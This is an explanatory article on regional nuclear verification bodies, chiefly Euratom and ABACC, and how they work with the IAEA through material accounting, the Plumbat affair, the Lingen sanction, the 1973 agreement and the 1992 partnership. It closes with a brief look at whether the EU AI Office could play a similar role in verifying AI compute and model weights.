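# Regional verification bodies between states and international inspectors, from Euratom and ABACC to the EU AI Office

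## What a regional verification body does

A regional verification body is an organisation of several states that checks, on their territory, whether they and their companies keep an agreement. It stands between those states and a global inspectorate. The nuclear field has two such bodies. The European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) covers the 27 members of the European Union, and its inspectors work for the European Commission. The Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) sends inspectors from each country to the other's plants. Both work beside the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which in 2024 checked on 190 states, with more than 3,000 visits and other field activities at over 1,300 sites. The Commission now also has an AI Office, which enforces EU rules on AI models, and this raises the question of whether a regional body could do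 similar work under a future global agreement on AI.

The nuclear bodies apply safeguards, which are accounting, measurement and inspection meant to detect the diversion of nuclear material from peaceful use. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, every member state without nuclear weapons must accept IAEA safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear material. The IAEA (2022) defines diversion in its safeguards glossary as removing such material to make a nuclear explosive "or for purposes unknown". Because the definition includes unknown purposes, inspectors do not have to prove that anyone is building a bomb.

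The IAEA measures the danger in "significant quantities", the rough amount of nuclear material from which someone might be able to make a bomb. This is 8 kg for plutonium. For the low-enriched uranium in ordinary power-station fuel, it is 75 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The danger also depends on how long a diverter would need to make bomb components, which is 7 to 10 days from plutonium metal but 3 to 12 months from low-enriched uranium.

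### One drum of uranium, four levels

Suppose a plant in one EU country sends a drum of uranium dioxide powder to a fuel factory in another. The sending plant is the operator, the lowest of the four levels. Its staff weigh the drum and record a shipment of 100 kg of uranium in the ledger. Each plant consists of one or more "material balance areas". *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025) requires that the amount of nuclear material in each transfer into or out of an area can be determined, as well as the amount inside it when necessary.

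At the factory the staff weigh the drum again and get 95 kg. (The two weights come from the IAEA glossary's example of a "shipper/receiver difference".) If the powder is enriched to 4 percent, the missing 5 kg contains only 0.2 kg of uranium-235, and a thief would need 375 such gaps to collect one significant quantity. But a patient thief would take a little at a time and hide the loss in differences between scales, so the factory has to record the gap and somebody has to explain it. If the sending plant used the wrong weight for the empty drum, it files a correction, and both ledgers then read 95 kg.

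A national authority oversees the operators. In a country without a regional body, it collects the plants' reports, checks them and sends them to the IAEA in Vienna. Britain, which left Euratom in 2020, is an example. Its Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) polices British operators and helps the IAEA do its work there, according to ONR's *Safeguards Annual Report 2025*. In the period covered by ONR's *Safeguards Annual Report 2024*, its staff made 26 on-site inspections, some to test whether plants' accounts matched their filed reports.

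Reporting works differently inside the EU, as Anne-Friederike Mildenstein, a legal officer at the Commission, explains in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 114* (2026). Both plants report directly to the Commission, the regional authority, and must tell their national authorities that they have done so. The national governments have no right to intervene. The Commission keeps central accounts, analyses the figures and sends the IAEA monthly reports of inventory changes. It therefore has the records from both the plant that sends the drum and the plant that receives it, whereas two national authorities would each have only one plant's records.

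The IAEA is the fourth level. Its staff match domestic and international shipments against receipts and ask about any that do not match. They ignore unmatched amounts below about 0.002 of a significant quantity, which for our powder is a little under 4 kg of uranium. A whole drum that went missing between the two plants would far exceed that amount.

### The material balance

So far the drum is only an entry in several sets of books. To find out whether the books are right, the factory has to stop and count. Between two such counts it draws up a material balance: opening stock, plus receipts, minus shipments, gives the stock that ought to be there. Subtracting the stock that the staff actually find gives the "material unaccounted for". With invented figures:

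| Entry | Uranium (kg) |
|---|---|
| Opening stock, as counted | 500 |
| Plus receipts, including the drum | + 300 |
| Minus shipments of finished fuel | − 280 |
| Stock according to the books | 520 |
| Minus closing stock, as counted | − 518 |
| Material unaccounted for | 2 |

Two kilograms unaccounted for does not necessarily mean that someone stole material, because powder clings to pipes and every measurement has an error. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of about 0.3 percent when a uranium fuel factory closes its balance. For a stock of 500 kg, that is 1.5 kg, so a gap of 2 kg is unremarkable. If the staff had found only 505 kg, the gap would be 15 kg, ten times the expected uncertainty, and no inspector could attribute it to measurement error. At a power reactor, the gap should be exactly zero because fuel comes in whole assemblies that staff can count.

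The method is much weaker for more dangerous material. For plants that separate plutonium from spent fuel, the expected uncertainty is 1 percent. If such a plant handles 800 kg of plutonium between two counts, the uncertainty is 8 kg, which is one significant quantity, so even flawless bookkeeping could miss enough plutonium for a bomb. Inspectors therefore add seals and cameras, and may ask for stock figures in nearly real time.

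A material balance also covers only recorded material, so it cannot detect a secret plant that uses its own secret uranium. The IAEA's main tool for finding undeclared activities is the additional protocol, an agreement under which a state gives the agency more information and wider access.

### From the count to a conclusion

The IAEA checks the factory's figure of 518 kg. Its inspectors come at or soon after the stocktaking with the operator's list. They count items, weigh some of them, measure radiation, and take samples for laboratories to analyse. The agency usually reports the results within 60 days of an inspection. After checking the balance, it sends a second statement that includes the amount unaccounted for.

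The final product is a conclusion about the state as a whole, which the IAEA draws once a year from everything it knows about the state and reports to its Board of Governors. It doesn't mention our drum separately. The strongest version, the "broader conclusion", is that all nuclear material in the state remained in peaceful activities, and it requires an additional protocol. According to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), 75 states received it in the report for 2025. It has practical value for them because the IAEA can inspect a state less when it has enough confidence in that state, as Olli Heinonen, then head of the safeguards department, explained in the agency's *Agreement Reached on Integrated Safeguards in European Union* (2010).

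The IAEA can also decline to draw a conclusion without accusing a state of anything. For 2025, it drew no conclusion about material that Iran had earlier declared at several facilities, because it could not verify the material. It also draws none for states where outdated protocols, written for countries with very little nuclear material, restrict its checks.

The IAEA must still reach an independent conclusion when a regional body has already inspected the same factory. This means a finding on compliance based on evidence the IAEA has checked itself, even if the two bodies share the fieldwork. The IAEA's agreement with Euratom and the EU states without nuclear weapons requires it to make its own measurements and observations, but also to take "due account" of how effective the European system is. These requirements are in tension because the IAEA saves no work if it repeats every weighing,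 but its conclusion is not independent if it only copies the European inspectors' figures.

Most practice lies in between. Since 1992 Euratom and the IAEA have followed the principle of "one-job-one-person", under which one inspector does a task for both organisations and quality checks allow each to judge the result. Marzo's talk in favour of regional systems, *Future Challenges of Nuclear Non-Proliferation and Safeguards* (2025), reports that ABACC and the IAEA also share equipment but draw separate conclusions. Two inspectorates can use the same scale and camera and remain independent as long as each can detect tampering with the equipment.

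### What the regional level adds, and what it costs

A regional body's obvious advantage is local knowledge, though national authorities may have more of it. *Implementing nuclear non-proliferation in Finland* (Hämäläinen and Karhu, 2008) reports that in 2007 the Finnish authority told two licence holders to correct their reporting and update the descriptions of their procedures, although neither the Commission nor the IAEA had made any remarks. The faults were in paperwork, and no material was missing. A regional body for two neighbours can perhaps know its plants as well as a national authority does, but one that covers 27 countries will depend more on the national authorities.

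Legal force is a firmer advantage, at least in Europe. The IAEA has to negotiate an agreement with each state or group of states, and no court has standing jurisdiction over disputes about what these agreements require. If the IAEA cannot verify that material has stayed in peaceful use, its Board can take the matter to the UN Security Council. Euratom's rules bind factories directly, and the Commission can punish those that break them. This power comes from the EU's legal order, so states that only set up a joint inspectorate would not acquire it.

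A regional body can also build trust between neighbours. A government may care less about a global assurance from the IAEA than about what happens in the plant across the border, and a regional body lets it take part in finding out. Marzo traces ABACC to a process of building mutual trust between Argentina and Brazil. Mildenstein, in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency bulletin, credits Euratom with greatly strengthening confidence among its members. Both writers are sympathetic to these bodies, and cause and effect are hard to separate, since states that deeply distrust each other are unlikely to found a joint inspectorate.

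Duplication is the most visible drawback. The operator, the state or regional authority, and the IAEA all test the same material balance against the same kind of uncertainty. An inspectorate exists to repeat some of these checks, but the repetition uses scarce money. Marzo puts the IAEA's regular safeguards budget at around €150 million and its inspectors at about 300. By Marzo's count, about 37 percent of safeguards spending in 2023 went on states that belong to Euratom or ABACC. That share alone does not prove waste, because some of these states have large nuclear industries that any inspectorate would have to visit often. But it does mean that deciding how far the IAEA may rely on its regional partners could affect a large part of safeguards spending.

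The more the IAEA relies on regional bodies, the less it observes directly. The European Commission already processes European operators' figures before passing them to the IAEA. An error or omission at that stage could go unnoticed in the figures the IAEA receives, which is one reason it also examines records at the plants and takes its own measurements.

Outsiders may also suspect that a club of states is inspecting itself. A regional inspectorate gets its funding and mandate from the governments whose territory it inspects, so if all of them preferred to overlook something, nobody inside the club would have a reason to object. Marzo argues that a credible regional body needs a robust legal framework, independence from governments, trained inspectors with proper instruments, criteria compatible with the IAEA's, and lasting political and financial support. The weak point is who decides whether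 a body meets these conditions. The IAEA treats the technical capability of a state or regional system as one factor in planning its inspections, but Marzo complains that it has never published its standard for judging such a system effective and has ignored proposals for auditing regional findings statistically. Without a known standard, neither a regional body nor its sceptics can show whether it has earned more reliance.

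### Compute, model weights and AI models

Applying these ideas to AI requires three terms. Compute is the processing used to train or run a model, and engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Model weights are the numbers set during training; anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose AI model is one that can perform many different tasks, like the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. The Act classifies the most capable of these models as posing "systemic risk".

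Model weights and compute are harder to account for than uranium. If a thief takes the drum, the factory's closing stock falls by 95 kg and the balance shows a gap, but a thief who copies a file of weights leaves the original in place, so a stocktaking finds nothing missing. Compute is difficult for a different reason. Nobody can store an idle hour of a chip for later, and chips that have just trained a dangerous model look the same as chips that have forecast the weather. An inspector can weigh a drum again a month later, but to learn what a data centre computed last month, they would need records made at the time and some reason to trust them. Inspectors can count the chips, much like fuel assemblies, but the count does not reveal what the chips did.

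There is no global AI inspectorate, and no global agreement for one to verify, so a regional body between AI companies and such an inspectorate is only a possible design. Euratom and ABACC offer precedents, but they check nuclear material, which, unlike AI, can be weighed.

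## Euratom builds its inspectorate and signs with the IAEA, 1957 to 1977

Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany signed the Euratom Treaty in Rome on 25 March 1957. Europe was short of energy, and the six governments were more concerned with building a nuclear industry quickly than with non-proliferation. According to Mildenstein's article for the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, they wrote safeguards into the treaty mainly to satisfy the United States, then the world's largest supplier of nuclear material, which would export only for civilian use and wanted the material to stay traceable. Mildenstein also mentions a second motive, keeping West Germany from building nuclear weapons.

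A common inspectorate suited both American suppliers and West Germany's neighbours better than six national ones. The suppliers could deal with one office that followed the material across borders, and the neighbours did not have to rely on assurances from West German officials. The first inspectors started work in 1960.

### The inspectors' powers

Articles 77 to 85 of the treaty contain the safeguards powers, and they have changed little since 1957. In the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016), Article 77 requires the Commission to satisfy itself that nuclear materials are "not diverted from their intended uses as declared by the users" and that the Community keeps any safeguards commitments it has made to outside countries or organisations. The first requirement covers only whether a firm uses its material as declared, so even a military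 use would pass if it were openly declared. France, which tested its first bomb in 1960, was unlikely to accept anything stricter.

Operators have to declare the basic technical characteristics of their plants (Article 78) and keep records that allow the Commission to account for the material (Article 79). Plants that reprocess spent fuel, the step that yields plutonium, also need the Commission's approval for their chemical process. The IAEA has no such power over operators. Under Article 80, the Commission can order a firm to deposit surplus plutonium or enriched uranium in a store under its supervision, but the firm can have the material back as soon as it asks, so in practice the article lets the Commission watch idle stocks.

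Under Article 81, inspectors may go to any place at any time and see any data and any person, as far as safeguards require. The Commission consults a government once, before an inspector's first assignment in that country, and the treaty does not require it to warn the plant. National officials may accompany the inspector if they do not cause delay. If a firm refuses entry, the Commission asks the President of the Court of Justice for an order, and the President must decide within three days. In an emergency, the Commission can issue the order itself and seek the Court's approval afterwards. Either way, it depends on the national authorities to get its inspectors into the plant.

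The Commission can also act against a government. It can set a deadline for ending an infringement and, if the government misses it, go directly to the Court without the preliminary exchanges that EU law normally requires. For firms, Article 83 lists four sanctions in order of severity:

- a warning
- the loss of special benefits, such as financial or technical help
- up to four months under an administrator or board, which the Commission and the government choose together
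- the withdrawal of some or all of the firm's nuclear material

The sanctions do not include fines, which leaves a wide gap between a warning and having outsiders run part of the company. An appeal to the Court suspends the sanction unless the Court orders otherwise.

Article 84 forbids the inspectors to discriminate between materials according to their use, so a civil reactor in France gets the same treatment as one in Belgium. It also excludes material for "defence requirements" from safeguards once special processing for that purpose has begun, and later while the material is in a military establishment. Safeguards therefore apply until a weapons programme takes over the material, and the Commission cannot check what happens after that. Mildenstein writes that military material falls under national authority, citing two judgments from 2005 and 2006 in cases that the Commission brought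 against Britain. In member states without nuclear weapons, all nuclear material stays under Euratom safeguards.

### The Plumbat affair

Eight years after the inspectors started work, they lost track of 200 tons of uranium. On 17 November 1968 the freighter *Scheersberg A* left Antwerp for Genoa with 560 drums of yellowcake, a crude uranium concentrate. Fifteen days later it docked at Iskenderun in Turkey without the cargo. *HIGH SEAS*, a 1977 investigation by TIME, attributed the operation to Israeli intelligence, which wanted uranium for the reactor at Dimona without buying it openly. The drums carried the innocent label "plumbat", a lead derivative, and Euratom named the affair after it.

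The plotters had adapted their plan to the Community's rules. The buyer, a West German petrochemical company called Asmara Chemie, had first ordered the uranium for a firm in Casablanca. Morocco was outside the Community, and TIME reported that such an export needed a special permit. So in August 1968 the parties amended the contract, and Asmara and the Belgian seller told the Community that the uranium would go to SAICA, a paint company in Milan, which made the shipment internal trade. Neither Asmara nor SAICA had any history with uranium, and a few questions about either company would have revealed this.

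Euratom discovered the loss late, by the same comparison of shipper and receiver that would expose a missing drum between two plants. About two months after the ship sailed, it sent SAICA a routine question asking whether the uranium had arrived, and SAICA answered that it had not. By then the *Scheersberg A* had been empty for some six weeks. Euratom opened an inquiry, but TIME found that the agency's lack of police powers hampered the search, and after a few months Euratom turned to the security services of Western governments. West Germany began an investigation in 1969 and abruptly stopped it.

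TIME's sources explained this by saying that the government in Bonn had agreed to let Israel disguise the purchase as a private deal in return for access to an Israeli method of uranium separation. Officials in Bonn would neither confirm nor deny it. If the account is right, a member government helped deceive the Community's inspectors. The treaty lets the Commission take a government to court, but the Commission must first find out what the government did, and in this case it relied on national police and security services to do so.

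Yellowcake needs extensive processing before it can be used in a bomb, so American officials took the loss calmly. But Israel had a reactor to put the uranium in and, TIME believed, completed a plant for reprocessing the spent fuel in 1969.

The loss did not become public until 1977, when Paul Leventhal, a former counsel to a US Senate committee, disclosed it at a conference in Salzburg. Community officials then confirmed it. On 10 May the Commission had to answer a question from the Socialist Group in the European Parliament, and its reply is in *Statement by Dr. Guido Brunner, Member of the Commission* (Brunner, 1977). The Commission sanctioned none of the companies under Article 83. It first used that article in 1990, against a firm that had lost three boxes by accident and reported the loss itself.

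### The fuel plant at Lingen

The firm was Advanced Nuclear Fuels, which made reactor fuel at Lingen in West Germany and regularly received material from its parent company in Richland, Washington State. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 1 August 1990* (1990) describes almost hour by hour what went wrong. On 8 May 1990 workers moved a pallet with four boxes of uranium to take one out. They then put the pallet outside by mistake, next to the store for empty containers, and forgot it. Three days later another employee, who was loading 72 empty containers for Richland, saw the pallet. Its containers carried radioactivity labels, but because they stood among the empty ones, the employee assumed that they were empty too and replaced the labels with ones marking them as empty.

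The boxes went by lorry to Luxembourg airport, by cargo plane to Seattle and by road to Richland, where staff found the uranium on 15 May during a routine radiation check. The seals showed that nobody had taken anything out. Lingen informed the Commission the next day.

The boxes weighed 147 kg and contained roughly 5 kg of uranium-235, about a fifteenth of the IAEA's significant quantity. Under the Commission's general regulation, a firm had to give notice of an export only if it exceeded one "effective kilogram", a unit that multiplies the weight of enriched uranium by the square of its enrichment. The three boxes came to about 0.2 effective kilograms, but the Commission's 1985 special rules for Lingen required notice of smaller exports too. Lingen had also failed to record the change in its stock.

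The Commission accepted that the mistake was unintentional and that no material had been diverted. The annual stocktaking had found a difference of only about 0.1 percent between the books and the actual stock. The Commission still rejected a warning as too mild, because the plant regularly shipped such containers and had no second check that would have caught the mistake. It placed the plant under administration for four months, for safeguards matters only. On those matters, the administrators could enter every office, read every document and give any instruction to managers or staff. Their job was to correct the plant's internal rules and make sure people followed them.

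According to a follow-up decision by the European Commission (1990), the German government agreed to the appointments on 15 August, the day of the deadline. The administrators' term ran from 21 August to 21 December, according to a Court order in the legal database Lexploria. The company challenged the sanction. Mildenstein cites the Court's 1993 judgment for the principle that the Commission may act against past infringements as well as continuing ones. This mattered because the uranium had turned up months before the sanction began.

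The Lingen case shows that the Commission could intervene in a private company and change how it worked, faster than any international inspectorate could. It is weaker evidence that Euratom could detect problems itself, because the parent company discovered the uranium and Lingen reported it. The Commission has also used its powers sparingly. Mildenstein counts eight sanctions between 1990 and 2006, and all except Lingen's were warnings, two of them unpublished. Five of the eight went to British or French sites, including Sellafield and Cadarache, so the Commission did at least use Article 83 on civil plants in states with nuclear weapons.

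### The charge of self-inspection

The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968, a few months before the *Scheersberg A* sailed. It would require five of the six Euratom states to accept IAEA safeguards, adding a second set of inspectors in plants that Euratom already inspected. France would be exempt as a nuclear-weapon state, so a German or Belgian fuel company would have to admit IAEA inspectors while its French competitor would not.

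The Community's members worked to protect their own system while governments were still drafting the treaty. Mildenstein recounts that they suggested the wording that allows states to conclude safeguards agreements with the IAEA "either individually or together with other States". It does not name Euratom, and any group of states can use it. When the five signed, they added the condition that safeguards take the form of a "verification agreement" among the Community, the states and the IAEA, which must leave their existing rights and obligations intact. By verification they meant that Euratom would go on inspecting the plants and the IAEA would check Euratom.

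Critics outside the Community, above all the Soviet Union, called this self-inspection, and they had a case. Euratom's inspectors came from the countries they inspected, which were military allies. The treaty that created the inspectorate also required the Community to help the nuclear industry grow. And under Article 77, inspectors checked whether materials were used as declared, so a clean report from Euratom did not establish quite what the Non-Proliferation Treaty required.

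The Europeans could answer that their inspectors worked for the Commission, not for any government. Those inspectors also had wider access to plants than the IAEA was ever likely to get, and a court could enforce it. This is a good answer to the fear that one state might cheat and pressure its own officials, but it does little to reassure an outsider who fears that all the members would rather not know about cheating.

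The Plumbat affair was the best evidence for either side, but few outsiders knew of it because it stayed secret until after the argument was over. It would have embarrassed Euratom badly, but it would not have proved that the IAEA could do better. Under the safeguards agreement eventually reached, full IAEA accounting begins only when uranium is pure enough for making fuel or for enrichment, and yellowcake is not that pure. The IAEA is told only about imports and exports of cruder material, and a declared shipment from Antwerp to Genoa would have been neither.

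### The 1973 agreement

The parties signed the agreement on 5 April 1973. The IAEA published it as INFCIRC/193, and specialists still call it that. Likumi.lv's *Agreement between the Kingdom of Belgium, the Kingdom of Denmark* lists nine parties: Belgium, Denmark, West Germany, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Euratom and the IAEA. Denmark and Ireland had joined the Community that January. States without nuclear weapons that joined the Community later could accede by notifying the IAEA, once the Community had confirmed that it was ready to apply its safeguards there.

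The states promise to accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material, and Euratom promises to cooperate. The IAEA has the right and the duty to ensure that safeguards are applied. Under the compromise in Article 3, the IAEA is to verify the "findings of the Community's system of safeguards", as the Europeans had asked, but its verification must include "independent measurements and observations", to answer the critics. Much of the wording comes from the model agreement that the IAEA offers to every member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, with the Community in place of the state. Most of Euratom's special treatment is in a protocol at the end.

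Reports reach the IAEA through the Commission, which sends monthly changes in stock and a material balance after each stocktaking. If it suspects a loss above an agreed limit, it must report this without delay. The IAEA sends the Commission a statement of the stocks in its books twice a year, along with its inspection results and conclusions. National governments receive notice of inspections and can send someone along.

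The IAEA must take "due account" of the Community's system, and Article 81 gives it specific criteria for doing so, including whether operators are independent of the safeguards system, how promptly reports arrive, whether the figures match the IAEA's own measurements, and how much material is unaccounted for. A good record leads to fewer inspections. The agreement measures inspections in days of work by one inspector and sets a maximum for each larger plant. In the formulas for that maximum, E is the plant's stock or yearly throughput, whichever is greater, in effective kilograms. For plutonium, effective kilograms are the same as its weight in kilograms.

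| Type of plant | Maximum inspector-days a year | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor or sealed store | 50 | 50 |
| Plant with plutonium, or uranium enriched above 5 percent | 30 × √E, or 450 if that is more | 1,600 kg of plutonium: 1,200 |
| Other plants, such as ordinary fuel factories | 100 + 0.4 × E | 400 tonnes of uranium at 4 percent: 356 |

Under the protocol, the IAEA and Euratom agree on a lower figure for each plant that takes Euratom's own inspections into account, and this becomes the real maximum in normal times. The lower figure holds only as long as Euratom carries out the inspections it has promised and keeps sending its reports. If the IAEA believes that Euratom has fallen short, a joint Liaison Committee has to meet as soon as possible and can propose a new figure.

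Under the protocol, Euratom also draws up the inspection schedule in cooperation with the IAEA, and IAEA inspectors attend some of the visits. They are to observe Euratom's inspectors at work when that is enough for the IAEA's purposes. They receive a list in advance of the items Euratom plans to check, so that they can choose which visits to attend. They get Euratom's working papers for the visits they attend and its reports on the rest. This arrangement led to a good deal of duplicate work in the plants, and the two organisations did not tackle the problem properly until 1992.

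The IAEA kept real powers. It may examine the operators' records, measure any of the material, test the instruments, take duplicate samples, and use its own seals and cameras where the detailed arrangements provide for them. Some of its routine inspections may be unannounced. During a visit, its inspectors can stop observing and do their own checks if these are essential, urgent and unforeseeable. On routine inspections, though, they may go only to agreed "strategic points" in the plant, while Euratom's inspectors can go anywhere. If the IAEA finds the Community's information inadequate, it can ask for a special inspection with wider access, but the Community must agree. If the Community refuses, the dispute can go to arbitration or, in urgent cases, to the IAEA's Board, which can demand action.

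On paper, this answers the simplest form of the self-inspection charge, because the IAEA does not have to accept any figure it could measure for itself. The charge still holds to some degree, because an inspector who mostly watches sees what the other inspector has chosen to check, and Euratom had a large say in how often the IAEA came and where it could go.

The agreement entered into force in February 1977, almost four years after the signing. The Community first had to replace its safeguards regulations, which dated from before the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so that operators would keep the records and file the reports that the IAEA needed. The new regulation, which the operator at Lingen violated 13 years later, took effect that January.

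### France and Britain

France is not a party to the agreement, and neither is Britain, which joined the Community in 1973, because it covers only states without nuclear weapons. Euratom's inspectors still covered both countries' civil plants. Britain, Euratom and the IAEA signed a separate agreement on 6 September 1976. The practical details, known as subsidiary arrangements, took longer. The European Commission's *Draft Council Decision approving the "Subsidiary Arrangements" supplementing the Agreement* (1979) came three years after the signing.

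France had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In May 1975 it told its partners that it would negotiate with the IAEA, but only after Britain had signed and the Community had changed its regulations. The European Commission's *Annexes to COM(1977)519* (1977) set out France's terms. The IAEA could check material that France had explicitly chosen to submit, and the agreement must have no direct or indirect effect on anything else. The Commission supported the request because it wanted the principle that the IAEA verifies Euratom's results to apply throughout the Community.

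France got its agreement, which is still in force. The Commission reports to the IAEA on civil material in the French plants that the IAEA selects, and IAEA inspections are limited to particular civil installations. In Belgium or West Germany, both inspectorates covered all the nuclear material, while in France, Euratom covered the civil material, the IAEA saw the part of it that France had agreed to show, and neither had access to the military stock.

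## Duplicate inspections in Europe and the deal to share the work, 1977 to 1999

From February 1977 the IAEA could inspect plants in seven Community countries where Euratom's inspectors already worked. The 1973 agreement required the two bodies to avoid unnecessary duplication but left them to decide who would do what inside a plant. They settled on observation for ordinary uranium and joint teams for more dangerous material, and kept both arrangements until 1992. By 1990 the IAEA used about 3,000 inspector-days a year in these countries, far more than it needed.

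### Observers and joint teams

Observation applied to plants with natural, depleted or low-enriched uranium, such as the fuel factory that received the drum of powder. Euratom's inspector would have the drum weighed and write down 95 kg, and an IAEA inspector would read the same scale and note the same figure. According to Mildenstein, the IAEA sent as many inspectors as Euratom did, so that it could follow all their work. Its inspectors saw the weighing themselves, which is better evidence than a figure in a report. But the IAEA paid for a full day's work each time, and its inspector mostly watched.

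Joint teams worked at enrichment and reprocessing plants and wherever there was a lot of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. The Council, which represents the member governments, approved them in September 1977. The European Commission's *Draft Council Decision approving the "Subsidiary Arrangements"* (1979), written for the separate agreement with Britain, sets out how a team was to work:

1. The inspectors planned the sampling together and divided the tasks among themselves, with nobody in charge.
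2. Any member of the team could do a job that needed one person. If a job needed more, inspectors from both organisations had to be there.
3. The team used one set of working papers as far as possible, checked the data for gaps and errors, and gave each organisation an identical copy.
4. Each organisation could analyse samples itself where it needed to.
5. The team put one agreed seal on a container, or two different seals until the organisations had found one that both accepted.
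6. Requests to the operator normally went through the Euratom inspector. The IAEA inspector came along whenever the IAEA thought it necessary.

Letting one person do a one-person job should have prevented much of the duplication, but the planning figures in the same document show little sign that it saved time. One example is a plant making mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel, a blend of plutonium and uranium oxides, with 300 kg of plutonium in stock. Euratom was to spend 530 inspector-days a year there and the IAEA 500. The plan lists 13 activities, and the two allocations are identical for 11 of them. Each inspectorate has 80 days for radiation measurements, for example, and 40 for examining records. In principle, a team could have split the 160 days of measurements between its members without doing anything twice. But each allocation also included 100 days for visits to additional points in the plant,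 and the Commission noted that this figure was not based on any calculation.

The formula in the 1973 agreement sets a maximum of about 520 IAEA inspector-days for a plant with 300 kg of plutonium. Euratom's own inspections were supposed to lower that figure, but in this example Euratom's 530 days of work reduced it by only about 20, to the IAEA's 500.

Both the Commission and the IAEA had reasons to leave the inspection arrangements alone. The rules for calculating inspection effort dated from 1971 and 1972, and nobody had revised them by 1979. The Commission wrote a new text for Britain because it feared that changing the original would upset the "delicate compromises" it had reached with the IAEA after long and difficult talks. The IAEA had to make independent observations, and the surest way to do so was to have its own inspectors present.

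### The 1991 review

The IAEA could not afford this indefinitely. Its largest contributors had pressed since 1985 for no real growth in its budget, while the amount of nuclear material under its safeguards kept growing. In September 1991 the senior members of the Liaison Committee, through which the IAEA and Euratom manage their agreement, set up a working group to look for improvements. The review found a high level of duplication. It also found that the IAEA was using far more inspectors for safeguards in the Community than elsewhere.

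*Safeguards in the European Union* (1995), by Thorstensen and Chitumbo, both officials in the IAEA's safeguards department, reports that fuel fabrication plants accounted for 60 percent of the inspection effort under the 1973 agreement. The IAEA needed 650 and 400 inspector-days a year at two MOX plants and 450 at one uranium fuel plant. The article calls these extreme cases, but together they come to 1,500 inspector-days, half of the IAEA's total in these countries.

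The article lists 257 places that the new arrangements were to cover, and only seven of them made fuel. Half of the 257 were minor locations with small amounts of material, and another 46 were research reactors and similar installations. Fuel factories took so much work because inspectors had to weigh and sample loose powder as well as count assemblies.

The laboratories duplicated work too. In 1990 the IAEA took more than 300 samples in the Community for analysis. Thorstensen and Chitumbo assume, without giving a count, that Euratom took at least as many. They judge that about half of the total would have been enough.

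The two bodies were also developing different video surveillance systems, although they had agreed ten years earlier to cooperate on such work. *Main features of the Euratom-IAEA safeguards R and D cooperation programme* records that an exchange of letters in May 1981 named "containment and surveillance" (seals and cameras) as one of the areas for joint research. This general commitment evidently had little effect while each inspectorate could still buy its own cameras.

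### The New Partnership Approach

The working group recommended ending both observation and joint teams. On 28 April 1992, Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General, and Cardoso e Cunha, the European commissioner responsible for Euratom, signed the New Partnership Approach in Brussels. That July, a technical group began working out the details for each type of plant.

The two inspectorates agreed to plan inspections together and to use the same procedures, methods and instruments. They would replace inspectors with equipment where possible. They would share laboratories to reduce the number of samples taken, transported and analysed, and would cooperate on research and on training inspectors. Inside the plants they would follow "one job, one person", backed by quality controls.

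Other governments could have objected that the IAEA was handing its work to the Europeans. In June 1992 Blix told the IAEA's Board that a genuine partnership should be acceptable to the members, but that anything "tantamount to a delegation of our safeguards tasks to our partners" would not be. The IAEA would need access to all necessary information and would draw its own conclusions. According to Mildenstein, each organisation also kept the right to decide which activities it needed to reach its own conclusion. The shared work covered only inspections under the 1973 agreement, so Euratom could still carry out others under its own treaty.

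The scheme for ordinary power reactors, those without MOX fuel, was to work like this:

1. Once a year, inspectors check the plant's whole stock of nuclear material.
2. Three more visits follow at quarterly intervals, because the IAEA aims to detect a diversion of the plutonium in spent fuel within three months. One inspector from either organisation can make such a visit alone.
3. Between visits, sealed cameras watch the fuel. A Euratom inspector may install or remove them, and a device attached to each camera shows where this happened.
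4. Staff from both organisations review the recordings together in Luxembourg, where Euratom's safeguards office is.
5. Inspectors make extra visits when the plant ships spent fuel.

The article's site list includes 40 such reactors, which makes 120 quarterly visits a year. If the two bodies split these equally, each would make 60 visits a year instead of 120. In 1995 they were still testing the scheme at selected reactors.

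The details for each type of plant are in Partnership Approach papers. Mildenstein notes that these are working documents, which the Liaison Committee reviews and updates. He also says that if they conflict with the legally binding arrangements for a plant, those arrangements should prevail. This made the deal easy to adjust, and it needed no new treaty.

### One fuel factory before and after

The biggest change that Thorstensen and Chitumbo report was at a German plant that made low-enriched uranium fuel. When the IAEA's inspectors worked by observing Euratom's, the IAEA spent 450 inspector-days there each year. With about 225 working days in a year, that is two IAEA inspectors at the plant every working day, watching at least two from Euratom.

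Under the partnership, the two inspectorates agreed to verify the stock at such plants once a year and to make at most five routine visits in between. The IAEA's effort at the German plant fell to 65 inspector-days. The article does not break this figure down, but one possible breakdown is 25 days for the five interim visits, with one IAEA inspector spending a five-day week on each, and 40 days for the annual stocktaking, enough for four inspectors to spend two weeks there.

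A drum of uranium might now spend weeks in the factory without any inspector seeing it. The factory would still record its arrival, and inspectors could check that record against the sender's and look for the material at their next visit. The IAEA could accept such gaps because low-enriched uranium takes a long time to turn into bomb components. To monitor the flow more closely, Euratom and the IAEA were discussing instruments that would measure every finished fuel assembly without an inspector present.

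Long gaps between inspections are riskier with plutonium. At one MOX plant, the inspectorates planned to have inspectors on site four or five days a month instead of constantly, but only once instruments could monitor the flow of material between visits. The IAEA's effort there had fallen from about 410 inspector-days in 1990–91 to 290 in 1993, and the agency expected it to fall to 150 when all the equipment was in place.

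### How much work the partnership saved

The IAEA's total effort in these countries fell from about 3,000 inspector-days a year in 1990–91 to about 1,200 by early 1995, a drop of 60 percent.

| | IAEA inspector-days a year before | After | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| German uranium fuel plant | 450 | 65 | Fewer visits, one inspector on interim visits |
| MOX plant, partly idle | 650 | 330 | End of a labour-intensive scheme for tracking powder mixes |
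| Another MOX plant | 410 | 290 | Usually one IAEA inspector on interim visits |
| All plants in these countries | 3,000 | 1,200 | Partnership, plus the closure of two large plants |

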